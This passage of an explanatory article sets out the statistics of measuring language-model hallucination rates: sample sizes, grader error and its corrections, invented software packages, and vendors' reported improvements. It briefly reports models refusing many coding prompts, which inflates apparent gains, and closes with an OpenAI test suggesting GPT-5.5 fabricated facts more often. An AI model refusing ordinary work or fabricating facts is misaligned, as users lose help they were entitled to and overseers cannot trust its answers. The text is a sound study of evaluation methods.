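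With the corrected variance, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of about 13 points if each model answers once, and about 7 points if each answers ten times. A test of about 710 questions answered once could also detect a 7-point gap. Repeated sampling makes sense when questions are scarce and a program grades the answers. If people have to label every answer, labeling 710 per model takes far less work than labeling 1,980.

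Some teams instead lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Miller advises against this unless the system will also run at that temperature when people use it. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions, so its accuracy is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer and its measured accuracy is 75%, which is not the accuracy users would get at the original temperature.

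### Small tests with grouped questions

Bowyer and colleagues object that Miller's standard errors, even when adjusted for grouped questions, rely on a bell-curve approximation that fails in small tests. In simulations with up to 100 questions, the intervals for grouped questions contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy, varying around an overall accuracy, contained the true value as often as stated at every test size. In paired comparisons on small tests, the non-Bayesian intervals also contained the true value too rarely.

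The simulations favored the Bayesian model because they generated data from the same assumptions it used. When Bowyer and colleagues tried data that broke some of these assumptions, the Bayesian model still generally did no worse than the bell-curve methods. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since Miller's examples have hundreds of groups and Bowyer and colleagues accept his approach for tests with thousands of questions. A hallucination test with 500 questions about 50 documents falls between these cases, and the number of documents matters more there than the number of questions.

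More elaborate models are not always safer. In an early version of his simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a standard model for grouped data to right-or-wrong scores with weak grouping. The software estimated the variation between groups as zero, so the model ignored the groups without warning.

For a paired comparison, a team can avoid the approximation by tossing the coin once per document instead of once per question. In the example with 20 documents, the nonzero changes were +5, +5, −1 and −1, which total 8. If each change was equally likely to be positive or negative, the 16 possible combinations of signs are equally likely. Eight of them give a total of at least 8 or at most −8, so the p-value is 0.5. When the 12 changes are in 12 different documents, the same calculation gives 0.039, as in McNemar's test.

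## When the grader makes mistakes

The tests so far rely on every answer being graded correctly. With thousands of answers, the grader is often another language model, which also makes mistakes. Testing more answers does not remove these mistakes.

### The same medical answers under different graders

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a study's findings depend on its grader. They generated 3.2 million questions that patients might ask a mental-health chatbot, using 37 disorders, 518 invented patients and 48 writing styles. Three small models (Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, BioMistral-7B and MedGemma-4B) wrote 29,256 answers to a subset of the questions. The main graders were the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-13B. These three and a fourth model, which ran a more elaborate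 procedure, produced 684,000 evaluations.

The graders counted a sentence as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the medical literature or might harm a patient. They also recorded whether each answer recommended care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a test or referral. On these three treatment questions, the average Cohen's kappa between graders was 0.118. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, and a common minimum for human annotators is 0.60. Llama and Qwen had a kappa of 0.000 on tests and referrals even though they agreed on 96% of answers, because both answered no almost every time. Liu and colleagues report no kappa for hallucinations, but the average number of hallucinations differed significantly between some pairings of answering model and grader.

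Changing the grader reversed one significant effect. OLMo labelled a larger share of Llama's answers as recommending a visit when eighth-grade-level questions gave few details than when they were detailed. Qwen's labels for the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were significant. With Llama as the grader, no two writing styles differed significantly. No clinician labelled the answers, so nobody can tell which grader was right.

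Those graders are small and old, but newer ones also disagree. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models grade 200 answers from each of two systems trained to coach dental hygiene students.

| Grader | Marked as hallucinated, Granite-4.1-8B | Marked as hallucinated, Qwen3-8B | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) |
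| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) |

With GPT-6.1 Sol as the grader, a vendor could report that switching from Qwen to Granite nearly halved hallucinations. With any of the other graders, the vendor would have no significant result. GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught real hallucinations that the others missed, or it may have marked too many answers as hallucinations. DeShong and colleagues cannot tell which, because no expert has graded the answers.

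### From the true rate to the measured rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it marks, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its count includes the hallucinations it catches and the correct answers it marks by mistake, so

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a hypothetical grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 80% of hallucinations and 5% of other answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinations, it flags 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of all answers. If a new version of the model lowers the true rate to 8%, the grader flags 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 11.0%. The measured rate therefore falls by 1.5 percentage points when the true rate falls by 2.

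The grader shrinks the gap by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, which statisticians call Youden's index. Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 10%.

If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the errors make an improvement look smaller but do not create a false one. Detecting the fall from 10% to 8% with 80% power would then take about 7,200 answers per version, compared with 3,200 with perfect labels. Collecting more answers does not correct the measured rate, however. With 200 answers, the normal 95% confidence interval around a measured 12.5% runs from 7.9% to 17.1% and includes the true 10%. With 5,000, it runs from 11.6% to 13.4% and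 excludes the true rate.

Real graders can agree well with people and still be far off on the rate of wrong answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. It missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong. With these error rates, if 10% of answers were wrong, it would mark 17.6% as wrong.

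A grader's performance also depends on the task. The grader in *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning with images, agreed with human evaluators on about 90% to 92% of hallucination labels. But *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT graders caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health chatbot answers and 1.6% in another.

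### A significant fall when nothing has improved

A grader's error rates can also differ between two systems. Suppose a new system writes in a plainer style, and the grader wrongly flags fewer of its correct answers as hallucinations, so the grader's specificity rises from 95% to 97%. The true hallucination rate stays at 10%.

old system: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

new system: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 10.7%

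With 5,000 answers per system, the grader marks 625 from one system and 535 from the other. A two-proportion test gives a *z* of 2.81 and a p-value of about 0.005. With 500 answers per system and the same rates, the p-value would be 0.37. A larger test therefore makes the vendor more likely to announce an improvement that does not exist.

At a true rate of 10%, a two-point change in specificity moves the measured rate by 1.8 points, but the same change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.2.

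Correcting both rates with the grader's error rates on the old system increases the apparent fall, which is false, from 1.8 to 2.4 points. The new system's corrected rate is (0.107 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 7.6%.

Fiedler (2026) found this problem with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than chance. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

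A small check would often miss such a difference. If the true hallucination rate is 10%, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about 180 correct ones, which is enough to measure a specificity of 95% to within about 3 points. Detecting the hypothetical rise from 95% to 97% with 80% power would take about 1,500 human-checked correct answers from each system.

### Thresholds tuned on machine-made labels

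The same errors affect a confidence threshold if a grader labels the tuning data. Suppose a company wants at most 10% of accepted answers to be hallucinations and uses the first invented grader. When the measured rate is 10%, the true rate is 6.7%, so the threshold is too strict and the system withholds more correct answers than it needs to. A target below 5% would be impossible to meet, because the grader would mark 5% of the answers as hallucinations even if all were correct.

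A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 99%, a threshold with a measured error rate of 8% has a true rate of 11.9%. Given enough answers, the scan from strict to permissive cut-offs would still certify this threshold for a 10% target, because its guarantee accounts for chance but assumes the labels are correct.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to convert a target for the true rate into a limit on the rate the grader reports. A 10% target would become a limit of 12.5% for the first grader and 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.10 = 6.9% for the lenient one.

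This conversion can still go wrong if the grader is less accurate on the answers that the threshold accepts. The model may give a plausible mistake a high confidence score, and the grader may then miss it. Suppose the first grader catches 80% of all hallucinations but only 40% of those among accepted answers. If 14% of accepted answers are hallucinations, the measured rate is 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 9.9%. Correcting this with the overall sensitivity of 80% gives 6.5%, less than half the true rate. A team should therefore measure the grader's error rates on accepted answers.

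Training a detector on machine-made labels carries a similar risk. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* warns that the detector could learn the grader's quirks instead of how to recognise factual errors. A test that uses the same grader would then give the detector credit for reproducing those quirks.

### Human labels on a random sample

The simplest remedy is to ignore the grader and have people label a random sample. Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 10% to 8% this way takes about 3,200 labels per version.

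To reduce labelling, Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled at random from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 2.46 points. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8, so grouping saved roughly a fifth of the labels. Grouping can help even if the confidence scores are not calibrated, but the groups need to differ in accuracy. Taking equal numbers from each group, regardless of size, raised the typical error to 4.56 points.

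Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers who settled disagreements between human annotators and language models about hallucinations mostly sided with the models. The models often gave detailed explanations, which may have swayed the reviewers.

### Correcting the rate and its confidence interval

A team that has graded thousands of answers by machine can combine them with a smaller set of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan-Gladen correction and include the uncertainty about the grader in the confidence interval. Let *h* be the true rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. With *n* machine-graded answers, and *n*₁ hallucinations and *n*₀ correct answers in the human-labelled set,

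variance = [*m*(1 − *m*) / *n* + *h*²*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*₁ + (1 − *h*)²*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Suppose the first invented grader has marked 5,000 answers, and people have labelled another 200, of which 20 are hallucinations. The three terms in the square brackets are about 0.00002, 0.00008 and 0.00021. After the division, the variance is 0.00056, and the 95% confidence interval is 10% plus or minus 4.6 points. More machine grading would reduce only the first term, which is already the smallest.

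The 200 human labels alone would have given an interval of plus or minus 4.2 points. In this example, the team would do better to ignore the 5,000 machine grades than to correct them this way.

The same problem appeared in tests with real models. Lee and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of answering model and grader on MMLU-Pro. Even under ideal conditions, correction reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of them, and on MMMU-Pro it did so in none.

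The measured error rates are also uncertain when the validation set is small. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) checked a grader of code hallucinations on 138 human-labelled responses and found a sensitivity of 93%. The published figures imply that the grader caught 42 of 45 hallucinations, which gives a Wilson interval of 82% to 98% for its sensitivity.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts from the grader's rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the grader overcounts on the human-labelled set. Suppose the grader marks 12.5% of the 5,000 answers. In the random sample of 200, it marks 28 answers (14%), while people find 22 hallucinations (11%). The estimate is

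12.5% − (14% − 11%) = 9.5%

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and gives the machine grades a weight that depends on how informative they are:

11% + 0.6 × (12.5% − 14%) = 10.1%

The sample contained more marked answers than usual, so the method lowers the human rate slightly. The best weight for this adjustment is close to the difference between the hallucination rates among marked and passed answers, which are 64% and about 2% for this grader. If the grader were guessing, the difference would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels. Without this weight, a poor grader can make the interval wider than human labels alone would, as *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) warns.

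The table compares the methods for a true rate of 10%, with the same invented grader and the same numbers of labels.

| Method | Expected estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 5,000 machine grades, uncorrected | 12.5% ± 0.9 points |
| 200 human labels only | 10% ± 4.2 points |
| Both, with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% ± 4.6 points |
| Both, with prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 3.6 points |
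| Both, with PPI++ | 10% ± 3.1 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 360 would without it. Unlimited machine grading would raise that figure to about 370. A team would still need about 1,800 human labels per version to detect a fall from 10% to 8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. For three of the six combinations of grader and model pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.

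The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points. So PPI++ corrected the bias, but these weak graders do not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

The human-labelled answers must also be a random sample of the answers under test. Most work on the method assumes that earlier results do not affect which answers are labelled, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that labels only suspicious answers, or reuses labels from an older system, breaks this assumption. The invented grader's two kinds of error would have cancelled out on an older system with a true rate of 20%. With labels from that system, basic prediction-powered inference would make no correction and report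 12.5% for the new system. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 10% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

When comparing two systems, a team should therefore label a sample from each. In the example where the grader's specificity rose from 95% to 97%, using 200 human labels per system with PPI++ would give an expected difference of zero, plus or minus 4.2 points. This would remove the false improvement, but the margin of error would be too wide to reliably detect a real fall of 2 points.

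Even separate samples may not be enough with a very poor grader. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true lead. Fiedler advises evaluators to report Youden's index for each system and to make weaker claims when the index is low or differs between systems.

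### Several graders

Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how well they agree. This needs no human labels, and if the graders' mistakes are independent, a majority vote can remove many of them. Three such graders, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would reach 89.6% and 99.3% by majority vote, and would measure a true rate of 10% as 9.6%. But if all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one grader, and their perfect agreement would be misleading.

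Disagreements between graders can also show a team which answers people should check first. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol marked 39 answers that no other grader marked, 29 from Qwen and 10 from Granite. These account for 9.5 points of the 17.5-point gap between the two systems. At two minutes per answer, an expert could check all 39 in less than an hour and a half and find out whether that part of the gap was real.

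## Reported falls in hallucination rates and what they count

A lookup can replace the grader for some hallucinations. Code from a language model often comes with instructions to install a package, a ready-made piece of software from a public registry. A program can check whether the package exists by searching the registry for its name. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and upload malware under it for programmers to install. Even with such a clear definition of an error, the reported rate depends on what researchers count and what they divide it by.

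### Invented packages in 199,840 responses

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often 16 models named software packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. About half the prompts are questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Half the prompts are for Python code and half are for JavaScript. Churilov ran all 39,969 prompts once on each model in April 2026. Five responses are missing, which leaves 199,840.

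A program extracted package names from the install commands and import statements in the code. A name counted as hallucinated if no such package existed when the model wrote the code, even if someone registered one later. Churilov looked up each name in two ways on each of two days in November, and treated it as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, had compared the names with lists from 2025. Live checks of the same responses lowered the five rates by 18% to 24%. The largest correction was for import statements in correct code, where the imported name can differ from the package name. For example, a Python program imports *yaml* from the package PyYAML. A vendor that improved its checker in this way between two releases could report a fifth fewer hallucinations without changing the model.

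The table gives the corrected rates. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Refusals | Responses with an invented package, as a share of all prompts | As a share of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
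| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate of the five models per package mention and the lowest per prompt. The samples are too large for chance to explain this difference in ranking. The 95% Wilson intervals extend 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points either side of the per-mention rates, and less than 0.2 points either side of the per-prompt rates.

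Churilov compared all ten pairs of models using chi-squared tests, which are equivalent to the two-proportion test for two rates, with the Holm correction. Seven pairs differed significantly per mention and eight per prompt. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini differed most per mention (by 1.38 points) but not significantly per prompt, while Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini differed most per prompt (by 1.24 points) but not significantly per mention.

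The tests on package mentions treat them as independent, but one response can contain several invented packages. If this grouping raised the variance by half, the corrected p-value for Haiku against Sonnet would rise from 0.012 to about 0.06, while the larger differences would remain significant. McNemar's test would suit the rates per prompt better because the models answered the same prompts. It might show a difference between Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini.

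### What refusals do to each rate

Churilov counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. Some Stack Overflow questions may not need code, so some of these responses may have been reasonable. A refusal contains no package names, so it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of a per-mention rate. In a per-prompt rate, it counts as a response without a hallucination. GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, refused almost a third of the prompts. Its rate among the prompts it answered was 3.1%, in the middle of the five models.

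The comparison also depends on how many packages each answer names. Calculated from the published counts, Sonnet named about 1.06 packages per answered prompt and DeepSeek about 0.67. A larger share of the packages DeepSeek named were invented, but because it named fewer per answer, its answers were less likely to contain an invented package.

Refusals can still affect the rate per mention indirectly, by changing which questions the mentions come from. On the Stack Overflow questions, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five models (1.5% and 1.8% on the two halves of the set). On the prompts written by a language model, its rates were 5.4% and 6.3%. The published figures imply that roughly 80% of its package mentions came from the model-written prompts, compared with about 70% for the other models. If its share had also been 70%, its overall rate would have been about 4.6%, and it would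 no longer have been the highest. Churilov also warns that the prompts it answered may not be a random subset.

The rate also depends on the programming language. Between 3.9% and 5.9% of Python prompts led to an invented package, depending on the model, but only 0.6% to 1.1% of JavaScript prompts did. The overall rates are based on an even mix of the two languages, which few programming teams have.

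A vendor could also lower the rate by blocking invented names, without making the model less likely to invent them. All five models invented the same 104 names, and a filter that blocked just those would remove 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions in this test (42%). The rate also excludes some dangerous suggestions, because it counts only names that do not exist. The models recommended at least 13 npm packages that had once contained malware and that the registry had replaced with empty placeholders.

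### The comparison with 2024

Spracklen and colleagues reported that, on average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models were hallucinated, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Churilov concludes that the leading models of 2026 have rates similar to those of the commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between the leading open and commercial models has closed.

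The commercial models have hardly improved, if at all. The three commercial models Spracklen tested had rates of 5.76%, 4.05% and 3.59%. Their simple average is 4.5%, so the published 5.2% seems to be a weighted average. Three of the five models Churilov tested had rates above 4.5%.

The 21.7% rate of invented packages for open models is an average over 13 models, most with 34 billion parameters or fewer, while DeepSeek's 4.80% comes from one much larger model. Comparing the two gives a fall of 78%, but smaller models may still invent packages as often as before. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found an average rate of 24.7% in Python without any defence. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

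The two studies also collected names differently, although both report a share of package mentions. Spracklen and colleagues read install commands, then asked each model which packages were needed, once given its code and once given the original prompt. They collected 2.23 million names from 576,000 code samples, or about 3.9 per sample. Churilov asked no follow-up questions and found about 0.7 per response. A model asked to list packages may invent more of them than one only writing code. If so, part of any fall between the studies comes from the difference in method. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which could lower their rates.

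### Halving the rate by answering half as often

In an invented example, an old system answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 100 wrong. One new version refuses every second question and is otherwise unchanged. Another refuses only 100 questions, 50 of which the old system got wrong.

| System | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong per question | Wrong per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
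| New, refuses every second question | 450 | 50 | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| New, refuses 100 chosen questions | 850 | 50 | 100 | 5% | 5.6% |

Both new versions halve the hallucination rate per question, and a two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.00002 for each fall. But the first version is no more reliable when it answers, and it gives half as many correct answers. The second can partly distinguish which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A buyer can tell the two versions apart only if the vendor publishes the number of refusals alongside the errors.

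### One third fewer

A fall from 12% to 8% and a fall from 1.2% to 0.8% are both a reduction of one third. The first spares users 40 hallucinations per 1,000 answers, and the second spares them 4. They also need very different tests. (The rates are invented, and the test assumes separate random samples of questions.)

| | 12% to 8% | 1.2% to 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 questions per version | 120 and 80 | 12 and 8 |
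| p-value | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| 95% confidence interval for the relative change | fall of 49% to fall of 13% | fall of 73% to rise of 62% |
| Questions per version for 80% power | about 880 | about 9,700 |

The interval for the relative change comes from the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. If the versions make *x*₁ and *x*₂ errors on *n* questions each, the standard error of that logarithm is

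√(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 2/*n*)

With 12 and 8 errors, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.45. The ratio is 0.67, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6, found by dividing and multiplying 0.67 by e^(1.96 × 0.45), or about 2.4. The standard error depends mostly on the small error counts, so a test of 1,000 questions gives little information about a relative change when errors are rare.

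Absolute hallucination rates let a reader calculate how many questions a test needs to detect a reported fall. xAI tested its Grok 4.1 model on a sample of real information-seeking questions from its users. VentureBeat reports that the hallucination rate in non-reasoning mode fell from 12.09% for an earlier model to 4.22%, a relative fall of 65%. About 190 questions per model would have been enough to detect such a fall with 80% power.

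Even when rates are public, it can be unclear what they count. xAI also used FActScore, a benchmark with 500 biography questions, on which the rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. Since 2.97% of 500 is 14.85, the rate cannot be the share of answers that were wrong in one run. FActScore normally breaks each biography into single facts and checks each one. If xAI did this, the facts would also be grouped by biography, like questions about one document.

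### OpenAI's announcements

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a technical document published with that model, gives more detail about the test.

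| | GPT-5.4 announcement | GPT-5.5 Instant announcement and system card |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rates | Not given | In a chart, not in the text |
| Source of prompts | Conversations that users flagged for errors | Fact-heavy conversations, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts |
| Number of prompts | Not given | Not given in the text |
| Unit | Claims, and responses with any error | Claims, and responses with any error |
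| Grader | Not given | A language model with web access |
| Refusals or abstentions | Not given | Not given in the text |
| Confidence interval | Not given | Not given in the text |

A reader cannot judge the precision of a figure such as 52.5% without knowing the number of prompts. If the rate had fallen from a hypothetical 10% of claims to 4.75%, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 independent claims per model to estimate the relative fall to within 5 percentage points, and about 250,000 to estimate it to within 1 point. In the system card, OpenAI calls the improvements in factuality significant but names no test for them, although it uses an exact McNemar test elsewhere in the card to compare how often the two models produce disallowed content.

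OpenAI says it chose these prompts to test difficult subjects and to get a sensitive signal for research, and that the flagged conversations represent cases in which errors harmed users' experience. It also says the resulting rates do not reflect how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. OpenAI is right about sensitivity, since detecting a one-third fall from 12% takes about a tenth as many questions as detecting one from 1.2%.

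Testing on flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 40 of those questions are the same for both. Users flag the old model's 100 errors, and the developer turns them into a test. If both models repeat their earlier answers, the old one gets all 100 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The developer could report 60% fewer errors, although the two models are equally reliable over the full 1,000 questions. The effect on OpenAI's figures depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI says only that users of its "prior models" flagged them.

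### Claims and whole responses

The published GPT-5.4 figures are 33% fewer false claims but only 18% fewer responses with an error. We would expect this gap if most responses in the test contained errors. Suppose each response contains ten independent claims. If the share of false claims falls from 15% to 10%, the share of responses with at least one false claim falls from 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% to 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65%, a relative fall of 19%. If the share of false claims instead falls from 1.5% to 1%, the share of responses with an error falls from 14.0% to 9.6%, a relative fall of 32%. The published figures are therefore weak evidence of high absolute rates, which would be unsurprising in flagged conversations. But they would also fit low rates if GPT-5.4 made more claims per response.

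OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if an old model made ten claims per response and 3% of them were false, 26.3% of its responses would contain an error. If a new model's claims were false 23% less often, 20.8% of its responses would contain an error at ten claims per response, and 25.5% would at 12.6. Users would get more correct claims from the longer responses, but would be almost as likely as before to come across a false one.

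That example assumes that "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims, which is how OpenAI worded the GPT-5.4 result. Taken literally, the phrase means that accuracy rose by a factor of 1.23. With a hypothetical starting accuracy of 75%, the share of false claims would fall from 25% to 19% on the first reading and to 8% on the second.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. The results suggested that the model fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, the opposite of the claim-level result on flagged conversations. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other, and plans to investigate.
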